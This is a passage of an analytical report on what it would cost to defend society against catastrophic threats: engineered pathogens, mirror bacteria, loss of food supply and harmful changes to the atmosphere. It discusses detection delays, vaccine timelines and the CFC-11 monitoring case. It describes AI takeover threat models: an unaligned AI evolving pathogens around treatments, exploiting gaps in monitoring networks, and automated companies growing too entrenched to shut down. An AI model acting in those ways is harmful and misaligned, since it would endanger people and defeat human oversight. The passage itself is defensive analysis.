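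His argument is convincing for a disease of one crop, and fairly convincing for the loss of all farming in the United States. It is weaker for countries with six months of food and little gas. He concedes that losing crops would make a mirror-bacteria crisis substantially worse. The people building food tanks would work in respirators and sleep in sealed rooms, and some of the factories they depended on might already have closed. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that relations between countries could worsen if the United States had plenty of food while others starved, and Snyder-Beattie agreed.

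Protecting ecosystems is a different problem from protecting the food supply, because food grown in tanks can replace a harvest but not a forest. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. Some species might die out from infection, and others because they depended on those species. According to the technical report behind the warning, as quoted by Hanks in The Debrief, releasing mirror-image viruses to attack the bacteria might reduce their numbers but had "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm.

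Biosphere 2 showed how little anyone knows about keeping even a small ecosystem going. Without any attack, most of its vertebrate species and all of its pollinating insects died out, while ants and cockroaches flourished.

A defender can store some of what it might lose. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway cost about $9 million to build and holds more than 1.3 million samples of crop seeds. Similar collections of wild seeds, frozen animal cells and soil microbes would be cheap compared with defenses that have to cover the land. But seeds are useful only if there is somewhere safe to plant them, and no collection contains a whole ecosystem.

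For these reasons, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) puts prevention first and treats countermeasures and resilience as "constrained contingencies." The costs support this approach. Snyder-Beattie cites an estimate that creating mirror bacteria would cost about $500 million, so food tanks for the whole world would cost about 24,000 times as much. The tanks would keep people fed but would not protect wild plants or animals.

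## Detecting an outbreak and producing vaccines in time

Masks, filtered rooms and stored food help only if people know that an epidemic has started. Snyder-Beattie's other two defenses, detection and medical countermeasures, determine when these measures begin and when they can end. Both have to keep up with the spread of the disease.

### How much time a warning gives

Snyder-Beattie wants health authorities to recognize any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world has caught it. If infections double every three days, authorities would have to detect the pathogen by the time about 0.1% of people, or 8.2 million, had caught it. Ten more doublings, which would take 30 days, would multiply that number by about 1,000, enough to reach everyone.

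More generally, suppose infections double every d days, a fraction f of people have caught the disease when somebody takes the sample, and the result arrives r days later. The number of days left is

d × log₂(1/f) − r.

A real epidemic slows as infected people increasingly meet others who have already had the disease. On the usual S-shaped curve, it would spread from 0.1% to about half the population in the same 30 days. The table shows the days left after detection at 0.1%.

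| Doubling time | No delay | 3-day delay | 7-day delay | 14-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 20 | 17 | 13 | 6 |
| 3 days | 30 | 27 | 23 | 16 |
| 5 days | 50 | 47 | 43 | 36 |
| 7 days | 70 | 67 | 63 | 56 |

With a doubling time of three days, the number of people infected grows 25-fold during a 14-day delay, so about 2.5% of people would have caught the disease before anyone saw the result. Cutting the delay to three days would help as much as making the system 13 times more sensitive.

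Governments also have to act on the warning. In January 2020, the World Health Organization declared an international emergency less than three weeks after scientists published the new coronavirus's genome. Most governments still waited until March to close schools and workplaces.

Doctors discover many outbreaks by noticing patients with unusual symptoms, which works badly if symptoms appear late. If symptoms take 30 days to appear and infections double every three days, about 1,000 people have caught the disease for each person who has fallen ill. If doctors needed 100 cases to see a pattern, about 100,000 people would already be infected when they saw it. If symptoms took 60 days to appear, about 100 million would be.

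HIV shows that this can happen naturally. Severe symptoms typically take eight to ten years to develop, and the virus spread for decades before scientists discovered it in the 1980s. An airborne disease with a similar delay could infect most of the world before people realized how dangerous it was. To detect it, a defender would have to keep testing people who feel well, even in years when nothing seems wrong.

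### From a sample to an alert

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so a laboratory can use it without knowing what to look for. PCR, the method used in most Covid-19 laboratory tests, is cheaper and more sensitive but detects only pathogens that somebody has designed a test for.

A single sewage sample can cover a whole city, but human viruses account for only about 1 in 10,000 of the RNA sequences in it, according to *New preprint* (McLaren, 2026). Most of the rest come from bacteria, many of which live in the sewer pipes. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a US research group now called SecureBio Detection, estimated that if 1% of a city's people caught a virus like the one that causes Covid-19 in a single week, about one sequence in ten million would come from that virus. For influenza, the share would be 10 to 100 times smaller.

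Nasal swabs contain much more of a respiratory virus. In a pool of swabs from 200 people, with the same 1% infected, about one sequence in 5,000 would come from the virus. But collecting swabs takes staff time. The group's staff get about 30 an hour by asking people in busy public places in Boston, and they had collected more than 16,000 by March 2026 (SecureBio, 2026).

Detecting a virus in sewage from airplanes may cost less than detecting it in sewage from a treatment plant, but airplane samples include fewer people, so they may miss rare infections. McLaren and colleagues compared samples from Boston's airport with samples from a nearby treatment plant and found that human viruses were typically 13 times more abundant in the airplane waste. With one person in 1,000 infected, this would cut the cost of the sequencing needed to detect the coronavirus from about $1,000 to $75. The comparison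 covered only 11 days at one airport.

In the laboratory, technicians extract the DNA and RNA, remove as much bacterial material as they can and put the rest through a sequencing machine, which produces short stretches of genetic code called reads. The group generates one to two billion reads from a typical sewage sample, at a list price of about $900 per billion pairs of reads. If 0.1% of a city's residents had caught a Covid-like virus that week, only 10 to 20 of those reads would come from the virus.

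Software then compares the reads with known viruses. It also flags sequences that are becoming more common, and reads in which part of a known virus is joined to something that does not belong there, which can be a sign of genetic engineering. An early version searched 35 billion read pairs and raised 14 alerts. Analysts could quickly dismiss 13, and the other was a known engineered sequence derived from HIV. When researchers added engineered virus particles to raw sewage, the software achieved 79 to 89% of the best possible performance.

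AI models now check the flagged reads first, which has reduced the analysts' work by about 80%, but people make the final decision about an alert. If an alert seems real, scientists can design a PCR test for the new sequence so that many other laboratories can look for it cheaply.

Snyder-Beattie expects AI to favor the defender here in the long run. He argues that if AI can redesign a pathogen to escape detection, it should be at least as good at recognizing one, because checking whether something is dangerous is usually easier than creating it. But a detection system picks up only a few fragments of the pathogen among billions of others, so it has less of the pathogen to examine than the designer had.

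SecureBio and its partners have shown that the method works on natural outbreaks. They once found measles in the sewage of more than a million people, only one of whom was known to be infected. They had detected measles 21 times by March 2026, but did not know how many cases they had missed.

Detection is still too slow. SecureBio's fastest warning came seven days after sampling, and 14 days is more typical. The OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio $17.2 million to cut the delay to three days, mostly through faster transport, automation and data processing.

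Sequencing would probably miss mirror bacteria, because the enzymes that laboratories use to copy and read DNA do not work on mirror-image DNA. Mirror-image enzymes might solve this, and Zhu's laboratory has made some. A defender could also look for unfamiliar microbes with electron microscopes or identify their molecules by mass.

### BioWatch

Tests of sewage and swabs detect a pathogen only after people have caught it. An air sampler could detect it within hours of its release, which matters most for diseases such as anthrax, where antibiotics work best before symptoms begin.

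The United States has run an air-sampling program called BioWatch since 2003. According to the National Academies' *The BioWatch System*, samplers were running in more than 30 metropolitan areas by the end of that year. They draw air through filters, which technicians take to public health laboratories. The laboratories test for DNA from certain pathogens, so they would miss an unfamiliar one.

The program had cost about $1 billion by 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times (2012). GAO, which audits federal programs for the US Congress, reported that confirming a pathogen took 12 to 36 hours. The Department of Homeland Security, which ran the program, tried to develop automated samplers that would take less than six hours, but the prototypes were not durable or sensitive enough, and it gave up in April 2014. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) recommended against any upgrades until the department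 had established what the existing system could do.

BioWatch raised 149 false alarms from 2003 through 2014, or about one a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). Officials had argued that the system detected something real each time, even if it was harmless. But a city can hardly close its subway or hand out antibiotics at every alarm, and after a few false ones people might ignore a real one.

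A planned successor had a similar weakness. HSToday reported that GAO had found pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can give off signals like those of a biological weapon. Homeland Security hoped software could learn to tell the signals apart.

BioWatch cost $87 million in the year before the 2015 report, or almost $3 million per metropolitan area. At that price, covering the more than 12,000 urban settlements the UN counts would cost about $35 billion a year, though most of them are much smaller than the American areas. This spending would not protect against pathogens that nobody had listed.

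### What worldwide monitoring would cost

Snyder-Beattie's budget of under $100 million a year for detection would pay for initial sequencing programs, which he thinks could provide a month's warning. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has proposed spending up to the same amount on a national system. Its plan includes:

- $44 million for nasal swabs from travelers at 20 airports, to find a respiratory pathogen before 0.015% of air travelers have caught it
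- $10 million for airplane sewage at six airports, to find one before 0.04% have
- $26 million for samples from patients who tested negative for known diseases

If infections doubled every three days and the disease were detected when 0.015% of air travelers had caught it, about 38 days would remain before it reached all of them. Most other people would probably catch it later.

The Nucleic Acid Observatory has raised its estimates of what early detection would cost. In 2024 its best guess was that a system costing $1.5 million a year could detect an engineered virus before 0.2% of people in the monitored areas had caught it. Sensitivity is roughly proportional to spending, so detection at 0.1% would have cost about $3 million. The group later estimated around $10 million for 0.1%, and stressed that the figure was still very uncertain.

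The cost of detecting a virus in sewage depends heavily on how much of it reaches the laboratory. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues used data from three US sewage studies to estimate the yearly cost at a single site. Detecting a virus before 1% of people had caught it would cost $52,000 to $141,000 if it were like norovirus, which people shed in large amounts in their feces, and $144,000 to $11.8 million if it were like Covid. For the Covid-like virus, detection before 0.01% had caught it would cost between about $2 million and over $1 billion.

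Differences in sewers and laboratory methods probably explain much of this range. Molecular probes that pick out known respiratory viruses cut the lowest of those estimates from $2 million to about $69,000, but they could make an unknown virus harder to find.

*U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) provides the best basis for a worldwide estimate. It describes a program in Houston that sequences sewage for as little as $500 per sample, or $52,000 a year for each site tested twice a week. The United States has been able to support about 1,500 sites covering 45% of its population, or about 100,000 people per site. At that density, the world would need about 80,000 sites, costing about $4 billion a year.

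The US actually spent much more, $360 million a year or about $2.30 per person covered, because the money also paid for airport testing, training and research. At that rate, covering the whole world would cost $19 billion a year. Many people have no sewer connection, so some countries would have to rely on swabs or other samples, which might cost more.

The $4 billion network might be too insensitive to give a month's warning. At list prices, $500 buys little more than half a billion read pairs. By Grimm and colleagues' estimates, sequencing that costs $52,000 a year would only just detect a norovirus-like pathogen at 1%. Combining data from many sites would make the network much more sensitive, but Adalja and colleagues found that US agencies often do not share data with each other.

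Checking the alerts would also take a great deal of work. If each sample produced half a billion read pairs, 80,000 sites would generate 80 trillion a week. At the early software's alert rate, those would trigger about 32,000 alerts a week. Even if AI handled 80% of them, people would have to review more than 6,000.

A defender could save money by monitoring fewer places in more depth. Kaufman (2024), in *Sample Prevalence vs Global Prevalence*, guessed that if a few well-connected cities around the world were monitored, a disease would probably reach the monitored population earlier than the average person. One commenter thought that adding more such cities would help little, because the disease would reach all of them at about the same time. Fifty systems at $10 million a year each would cost $500 million a year. Nobody seems to have tested monitoring only a few cities against an attacker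 that starts several outbreaks at once.

Sewage tests at large treatment plants also give later warnings in poorer areas. Syracuse University (2026) reported that more than 80% of people in poverty in New York State lived where an outbreak would have to exceed 10 infections before sewage tests consistently found it. Tests at smaller plants, which often serve wealthier communities, can detect a single case more easily. Ten infections is still far fewer than 0.1% of the world's population, so the delay matters more for containing a local outbreak than for warning of a global one.

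### American monitoring in late 2026

The United States has been cutting its spending on disease monitoring even as the technology improves. The CDC, the national public health agency, spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance from 2020 to 2025, mostly from emergency Covid funds. It received about $155 million for 2026, and the president requested $70 million for 2027. In May, the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026) reported that money for sewage monitoring would run out unless Congress provided more.

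Most existing sites use PCR to test for familiar diseases such as influenza and measles. The largest US network for sequencing everything in sewage had reached twenty cities by October 2025, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*.

In August 2026, the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats, proposed a more permanent arrangement, in which a law would set how much of the country to monitor and how quickly to detect a threat. A Biological Early Warning Trust Fund would provide money for several years at a time, automatically release more in an emergency, and match spending by state and local governments. Defending against a patient attacker requires this kind of funding because the attacker could wait until Congress lost interest.

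Homeland Security, meanwhile, wants more biosurveillance test sites and partnerships with industry, according to *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026). In November the department named eight finalists in a contest for AI that can find unknown threats in environmental sequencing data (Newsroom America, *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists*, 2026). The prizes total almost $1 million, which is small compared with the cuts at CDC.

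### The 100 Days goal

Once a laboratory has sequenced a new virus, scientists can start designing a vaccine. In 2021, G7 leaders endorsed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. CEPI, an international organization that funds vaccine development, had proposed the goal.

Britain authorized the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, about 326 days after the virus's genome was published. Design took very little of that time. Moderna settled on the sequence for its vaccine in two days and injected the first volunteer about two months later. Most of the remaining time went into trials.

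Even 100 days would be too slow for the disease in the earlier example. If infections doubled every three days without slowing down, one infection would become 8.2 billion in 99 days, so a vaccine would arrive too late even if somebody detected the first case. If infections doubled every seven days, a defender who needed 100 days would have to detect the disease by the time about 1 person in 20,000 had caught it, and would still have to make and deliver the doses.

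Vaccines can therefore arrive in time only if people first slow the spread of the disease. If masks and closures lengthened the doubling time from three days to ten, detection at 0.1% would leave about 100 days instead of 30. If they reduced each infected person's contacts enough, the epidemic would shrink, and scientists would have until the masks or food ran out to produce a vaccine.

### Doses for eight billion people

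Manufacturers produced about 11 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine in 2021. Giving two doses to each of 8.2 billion people would take 16.4 billion doses, or about 18 months of production at that rate. Making them within 100 days would require more than five times the world's 2021 capacity.

Delivery was also slow and unequal. It took until about November 2021, 11 months after the first authorization, for half of the world's people to receive at least one dose. By then, fewer than one in twenty people in low-income countries had received one.

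Governments paid from about $3 to more than $20 per dose. At $3 to $20, doses for everyone would cost $49 to $328 billion. Delivery at an assumed $3 per dose would add $49 billion, for a total of roughly $100 to $380 billion per pathogen, or more if people needed boosters. The US government spent well over $10 billion developing and buying the first Covid vaccines, but development alone would be a small part of the worldwide total.

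The first doses could go to critical workers. Vaccinating a billion of them would take 2 billion doses, which factories could make in a little over two months at the 2021 rate, at a cost of $6 to $40 billion. These workers face the most exposure, and vaccinating them would protect the factories that make everyone else's doses.

A defender could save time by paying for factories before they are needed. The Belfer Center's report proposes a reserve of private companies that would make their laboratories, computers and factories available in an emergency, much as US airlines agree to lend planes to the military. It also recommends developing prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause a pandemic. These prototypes would help most against a modified version of a known virus.

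### What AI can speed up

AI has made it much easier to design proteins that attach to a chosen target, as antibodies do when they disable a virus. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that about one design in a thousand worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025. A small team can now do work that would once have needed many more people.

Faster design would not have made Covid vaccines arrive much sooner, since designing them took only two days. For a drug or antibody, AI could save months of laboratory searching. But a new medicine still has to be tested in people, and it takes weeks for a vaccine to produce an immune response or for side effects to appear.

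Efficacy trials also have to wait for people to fall ill. Pfizer and BioNTech gave more than 43,000 people either their vaccine or a placebo, and based the final analysis on 170 cases of Covid. If most people were staying home or wearing good masks, a trial would take longer to reach that number. Researchers could instead deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, but that would be very hard to justify with a disease that has no treatment and kills nearly everyone who catches it.

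Regulators could instead approve a vaccine if it is safe in a small trial and produces the expected antibodies. For a very deadly disease, this would probably be the right choice. Even if everyone in the world were vaccinated, a side effect that killed one person in 10,000 would kill 820,000 people, far fewer than the disease would. The greater danger might be a vaccine that did not work, because people who trusted it would take off their masks.

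Better organization can shorten trials without lowering their standards. During Covid, Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled patients in hospitals across the country under one simple set of rules. Within about three months, it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The Belfer report recommends that major US hospitals maintain a permanent trial system with contracts agreed in advance.

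AI can help plan factories and find faults in production, but factories still need tanks, vials and raw materials, and someone has to deliver the doses. Until robots can do this work, the people who do it will need protection from the disease.

### Whether every pathogen has a countermeasure

Snyder-Beattie suspects that medical countermeasures are possible, in theory, against any biological weapon, though he calls this an open question. A pathogen has parts that human cells lack, and it needs some of them to infect people or reproduce. There are so many possible molecules that at least one should disable such a part without harming the patient. The defender can also study the actual pathogen, whereas the attacker has to predict every treatment the defender might try. Kaelber likewise expects AI tools for biology to produce cures before they cause harm.

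Even if a suitable molecule exists, scientists may not find it in time. They have worked on HIV for more than 40 years and still have no vaccine. Drugs control the virus, but patients usually have to take them for life because the virus's genes stay in the DNA of some of their cells. Rabies vaccine works well if given soon after a bite, but the disease is almost always fatal once symptoms begin. If an engineered disease had a long symptom-free period, a countermeasure could likewise come too late for people who were already infected.

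Pathogens can also become resistant to a treatment that works. In November 2020, US regulators authorized an antibody called bamlanivimab for Covid patients. Five months later, they withdrew permission to use it alone because new variants had evolved resistance to it. Soviet scientists deliberately made a strain of plague that resisted more than 15 antibiotics. An unaligned AI could keep changing its pathogens in response to each new treatment, and the defender would have to test and produce another one every time.

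Some countermeasures are also too expensive to give to everyone. The US government paid $1,250 per dose for the antibody bamlanivimab. At that price, one dose for each person on Earth would cost about $10 trillion. Antibodies make more sense for patients and a limited number of workers, at least until they are much cheaper to produce.

Mirror bacteria would be a hard test of Snyder-Beattie's view. Vaccines depend on immune responses that the bacteria would probably evade. People would keep breathing in the bacteria, so they might have to take mirror-image antibiotics continuously, which would give the bacteria more chances to become resistant.

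The cost of vaccination also rises with the number of pathogens. If an attacker released ten unrelated ones, vaccinating everyone against all of them could cost $1 trillion to $3.8 trillion, but the same masks and filters would work against all ten.

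## Monitoring the atmosphere and environment

People can live only within a narrow range of conditions. Even a healthy person resting in the shade would die within hours in very humid air much above 35°C, while many computer chips run at 80°C. Stronger ultraviolet light also causes more skin cancer.

An unaligned AI could change the environment on purpose, for instance by mass-producing the potent greenhouse gases that RAND called a true extinction threat, or the change could be a by-product of industry that machines run for other reasons. Either way, the defender has to notice the change, stop whoever is causing it, and perhaps undo the damage.

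### Harm as a by-product of industry

In the story Critch tells in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, automated companies gradually use up "resources critical to human survival but non-critical to machines." This happens only at the end, after people have realized that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. By then, people can't shut the companies down because the companies are too well defended and people depend on them too much.

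People miss several earlier chances to intervene. The companies sell goods very cheaply, so it is hard to prove in court that they harm consumers. They also pay each other in digital currencies, which leaves auditors little to examine. In one version, countries with loose rules attract the companies and their economies boom, while stricter countries have to relax theirs or fall behind. Critch argues that acting against a single company would not help, because competition would push another to take its place.

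Critch does not say how large such an industry would have to be, but we can estimate it roughly. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If solar farms supply about 10 watts per square meter of land, an industry using ten times as much energy would need 20 million square kilometers, more than all the world's cropland. It could build in deserts first, but it would eventually compete with farmers for land.

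Waste heat would become a problem later. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, which today comes to about 0.04 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface. At 100 times today's energy use, it would be about 4 watts, which would warm the planet by about 3°C in the long run, roughly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. At 1,000 times, most of the planet would probably be too hot for people. Energy use would take more than 230 years to grow 100-fold at 2% a year, but less than seven if it doubled every year. Solar panels would add much less heat than nuclear or fusion plants, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway.

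Oxygen is the least convincing of Critch's examples. Burning all the fossil fuel in the ground would use up only around 2% of the oxygen in the air, and the carbon dioxide would do enormous harm long before that.

People need special instruments to detect invisible changes, such as a rise in a gas that makes up less than a billionth of the air, but they could notice solar farms replacing wheat fields without them.

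### The CFC-11 case

The best evidence on how well such monitoring works comes from CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. The gas damages the ozone layer, which protects people and crops from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, countries agreed to phase it out, and production was supposed to end worldwide by 2010.

Two networks measure the gas. NOAA, the US agency for weather and oceans, runs one. The other is the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), an international group of research stations.

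Scientists saw the first signs of a problem well before the public heard of it. According to *Eastern China pinpointed as source of rogue ozone-depleting emissions* (Krummel, Dunse and colleagues, 2019), a 2014 study found that global emissions had stopped falling. In 2015, scientists at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, told their government that emissions had risen significantly since 2011. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues published evidence that emissions had risen by about 25% and that much of the increase came from East Asia.

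A year later, a team led by Matt Rigby and Sunyoung Park traced 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there had grown by about 7,000 tonnes a year since 2013. The team considered whether the gas was leaking from old foam in buildings and refrigerators, but MIT reported that the foam held far too little, so somebody had almost certainly started making CFC-11 again.

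NOAA scientists later added samples from research aircraft and traced nearly all of the increase to eastern China, temperate western Asia and tropical Asia.

The Chinese authorities closed some illegal factories and increased inspections. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, to around 52,000 tonnes, returning to their 2008 to 2012 level. The inspectors found only a small part of the production needed to explain the earlier increase, so the publicity may have persuaded other producers to stop.

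It therefore took about five years for anyone to publish the increase, and only a year or two more to end most of it.

### Tracing a gas to its source

Scientists first estimate how much of the gas the whole world emits. If B is the total mass of the gas in the atmosphere, τ is how long it lasts on average before breaking down, and ΔB is the change in B over a year, then yearly emissions are

E = B/τ + ΔB.

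The atmosphere contains about 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, which lasts about 52 years on average, so about 96,000 tonnes break down each year. From 2014 to 2018, the total fell by only about 0.5%, or 25,000 tonnes, a year, so emissions must have replaced the other 71,000 tonnes. By the end of 2019, the total was falling by about 1%, or 50,000 tonnes, a year, which implies emissions of about 46,000 tonnes a year. More detailed models give 69,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2018 and 52,000 tonnes for 2019 as a whole.

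The lifetime of CFC-11 is uncertain, but this has little effect on detecting a change. If the gas lasted 60 years instead of 52, both rough estimates would be about 13,000 tonnes lower, and the drop between them would be the same.

Comparing the two hemispheres then narrows the location. Air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so a gas released in the north is more concentrated there. From 2014 to 2017, the northern hemisphere had about 2.9 parts per trillion more CFC-11 than the southern. By 2019, the gap had shrunk to about 2.1.

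To find the region, scientists need stations close enough to record a spike when the wind blows from a source. The station at Gosan in South Korea takes a measurement every two hours and is about 1,000 kilometers from the suspected center of the emissions. A Japanese station on the island of Hateruma is about 2,000 kilometers away. The researchers used weather records to work out where the air in each spike had been, then looked for the pattern of emissions that best matched all the measurements. Because measurements from a few stations can fit more than one pattern, four modeling groups took part.

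The Ozone Secretariat (2024), the UN office that serves the Montreal Protocol, pointed out that this method cannot identify the activity that produced the gas. Rigby told Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, that the team could not tell whether the gas came from one place or several. Somebody still had to visit the factories to learn what had produced the gas and where.

### Gaps in the network

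Scientists put the first stations in remote places to measure the average state of the atmosphere rather than pollution from a nearby city. Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where Montzka's team found its evidence about East Asia, is more than 8,000 kilometers from that region.

The Korean and Japanese stations can measure emissions only from eastern China, western Japan and the Korean peninsula. The rest of AGAGE covers parts of North America, Europe and southern Australia. In 2019, Rigby said that nobody was monitoring emissions from India, South America or Africa. If the illegal factories had been in those places, scientists would still have noticed the global increase but might not have found the source.

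A similar gap exists for HFCs, the potent greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs. A panel that reviewed NOAA's monitoring laboratory found that official reports leave out about 60% of global HFC emissions (Grubišić, 2026, *GML Response to Panel Review Recommendations*). Much of this underreporting is probably legal, because the UN climate treaty does not require developing countries to report these emissions. But the panel called the lack of regional monitoring in those countries a "massive blind spot," and expected them to produce about 85% of HFC emissions up to 2050.

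The foam makers were trying to save money rather than defeat a monitoring network, but a hostile AI could study the network and exploit its gaps. But RAND's scenario would require a few hundred million tonnes of gas, tens of thousands of times the extra CFC-11 that eastern China emitted in a year. That much long-lived gas would spread around the world, and even remote stations would detect it if they were measuring that gas. The defender would probably notice a problem before finding the source of the emissions.

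### What monitoring costs

NOAA's Global Monitoring Laboratory spent $35.1 million in fiscal year 2024, according to *NOAA Global Monitoring Laboratory Overview* (Grubišić, 2024). The money paid for about 124 staff, four main observatories, and work on clouds, sunlight and airborne particles.

There seems to be no published total for AGAGE, but the Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* estimates what a new station would cost over five years:

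| What to build | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One station that analyzes air on site around the clock | $1.1 million | $2.4 million |
| One station that sends a daily flask of air to a laboratory | $0.5 million | $1.4 million |
| Ten stations, four of the first kind and six of the second | $10.4 million | $25.1 million |

The ten stations would fill the largest gaps. The instrument that separates and identifies the gases costs $400,000 to $500,000, and a 30-meter sampling tower costs $50,000 to $370,000, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Updates to the cost estimates associated with enhancing regional atmospheric monitoring* (2025). Running a round-the-clock station costs $114,000 to $287,000 a year.

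The secretariat assumes that a station can measure emissions from roughly 500 to 1,000 kilometers away. Covering all land outside Antarctica would take at least 43 stations at the longer distance, or 172 at the shorter one. Two hundred stations at the high estimate would cost $490 million over five years, or just under $100 million a year. That is about a fortieth of the cost of the cheapest worldwide sewage-sequencing network described earlier. The defender would also need more laboratories, calibration and modeling, but the network would still be cheap even if these tripled its cost.

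The monitoring network would take years to build. The secretariat recommends testing each site with flasks for about six months, then sampling every other day for two years before installing the expensive instruments. A trial station on Bhola Island in Bangladesh ran into customs delays and interference from local pollution, and its operators concluded that they needed two years of data before they could trust the results.

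Satellites can cover places without stations, but they cost more. The Inside Climate News article *Will NASA Kill a Pair of Critical Climate Satellites?* reports that two NASA instruments for measuring carbon dioxide cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build and launch, though far less to operate. A gas like CFC-11 near the ground is also much harder to measure from orbit, because there is so little of it.

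The organization behind the nuclear test ban treaty already runs a worldwide network of about 300 stations designed to detect nuclear tests that countries try to hide. The network costs roughly $130 million a year. Some stations detect explosions underground, in the oceans or in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive material. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon from more than 7,000 kilometers away. The Ozone Secretariat is considering some of the treaty's sites for its own instruments, since using an existing tower, building and power supply would save 22 to 58% of a station's cost.

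### Funding in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, NOAA's monitoring laboratory shelved a plan to hire more federal staff in January 2025, then lost people to dismissals, retirements and budget cuts. The administration proposed closing it and NOAA's other climate laboratories to save $102.3 million a year, about what the 200-station network would cost.

Congress refused, but the administration proposed the same closure again for fiscal year 2027, according to Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing*. In April 2026, a delay in releasing $4.28 million led to furlough notices for university staff who work at the laboratory. The government released the money later that month, and the university withdrew the notices (University of Colorado Boulder's *University statement on NOAA GML funding*, 2026).

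Other countries depend heavily on this laboratory. NOAA supplies 40% of the observations behind the global average for carbon dioxide and produces the reference gas that laboratories elsewhere use to check their instruments, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Scientists Anticipate Less Reliance on the US in Future Carbon Monitoring*. Europe plans to keep its own 38 carbon-monitoring stations running, but Oksana Tarasova of the World Meteorological Organization warned that nobody could quickly replace 30 years of experience in maintaining the standard.

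Satellites and ocean sensors have been at risk too. In 2025, NASA officials told staff to plan for shutting down the two carbon dioxide instruments, despite objections from 64 members of Congress (Eos, *NASA Planning for Unauthorized Shutdown of Carbon Monitoring Satellites*). In June 2026, *Scientists lose critical climate monitoring in oceans along nation's coastlines* (Hammerschlag, 2026) reported that the government was dismantling a $386 million network of ocean sensors. Later that month, Congress rescued a federal ocean research network, apparently the same one (Mulkey, 2026, *One federal research network got a reprieve. Others may not*).

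Although the network has lost staff in the United States, the Montreal Protocol's members have begun to pay for new stations elsewhere. In June 2026, their Multilateral Fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot stations and $1.8 million to keep three others running once they are built, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision taken by the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). The Secretariat's 2026 update on regional monitoring reports that by July, Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had expressed interest in hosting stations, and an additional calibration center in Europe had funding. The stations still need years of site testing, so they will probably not produce reliable estimates before about 2030.

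### Noticing, stopping and reversing

The networks that detected the illegal CFC-11 emissions cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and they also track many other gases. Nobody seems to have published the cost of stopping the emissions, but it was probably low because China already had inspectors and police, and foam makers could switch to legal chemicals.

Most of the CFC-11 released during those years will stay in the air for decades. Manufacturers also put an estimated 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 into foam, which will keep leaking the gas.

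Removing a gas from the atmosphere is expensive. Companies hope to capture carbon dioxide from the air for about $100 a tonne, though they charge several times more today. At $100 a tonne, removing one year's emissions from fossil fuels would cost about $3.7 trillion. The 200-station network would cost about $5 billion over fifty years, as much as removing about half a day's emissions.

A potent greenhouse gas would be even harder to remove because it would be spread so thinly. To remove half of it, the defender would have to pass about 70% of the world's air through a filter that caught every molecule. If that filter used as much energy per cubic meter of air as the makeshift filters used in buildings, the job would take about eight years of the world's electricity. Those makeshift filters catch particles, not gases, so someone would first have to invent one that catches the gas.

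The defender could instead cool the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. This is estimated to cost about $20 billion a year for each degree of cooling, far less than removing the gas. But planes would have to keep replacing the particles for as long as the gas lasted, possibly thousands of years, and the particles would not repair the ozone layer or restore farmland. If an attacker or a war grounded the planes, much of the warming would return within a few years.

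Early warning avoids these costs only if somebody can make the polluter stop, by force or agreement. China's government could close a foam factory, but in one version of Critch's story, governments could shut down the automated companies only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. More sensors would not help at that point. Monitoring is therefore most useful while people and their aligned AI still control most of the world's resources.

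### Slow gases and fast diseases

For a slow change in the atmosphere, defenders need steady measurements over many years more than fast results. Ralph Keeling, whose father began the carbon dioxide record at Mauna Loa, warned that scientists can never go back and fill a gap in the data. Scientists published the rise in CFC-11 emissions five years after it began, and the world still had time to act. A fast-spreading disease, by contrast, may leave only about a month between detection and the infection of most people, so a two-week laboratory delay can ruin the response.

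A disease spreads by itself, but a polluter has to pay to produce every tonne of gas, which takes raw materials, power and a factory that inspectors might find. But an epidemic eventually runs out of people to infect, while some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years after the factory closes.

The extra time depends on industry growing slowly. If a machine-run industry doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after a five-year delay. The defender would then need to find the source within months, so it would have to install and test its monitoring stations before the industry started to grow.

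## The total bill and its effect on long-run influence

The cost of defense depends mostly on how completely people have to isolate themselves from the outside world. Supplies for one very bad year would cost about half a percent of annual world output. Moving everyone into housing built like a high-security laboratory would cost several years of world output.

### Three levels of protection

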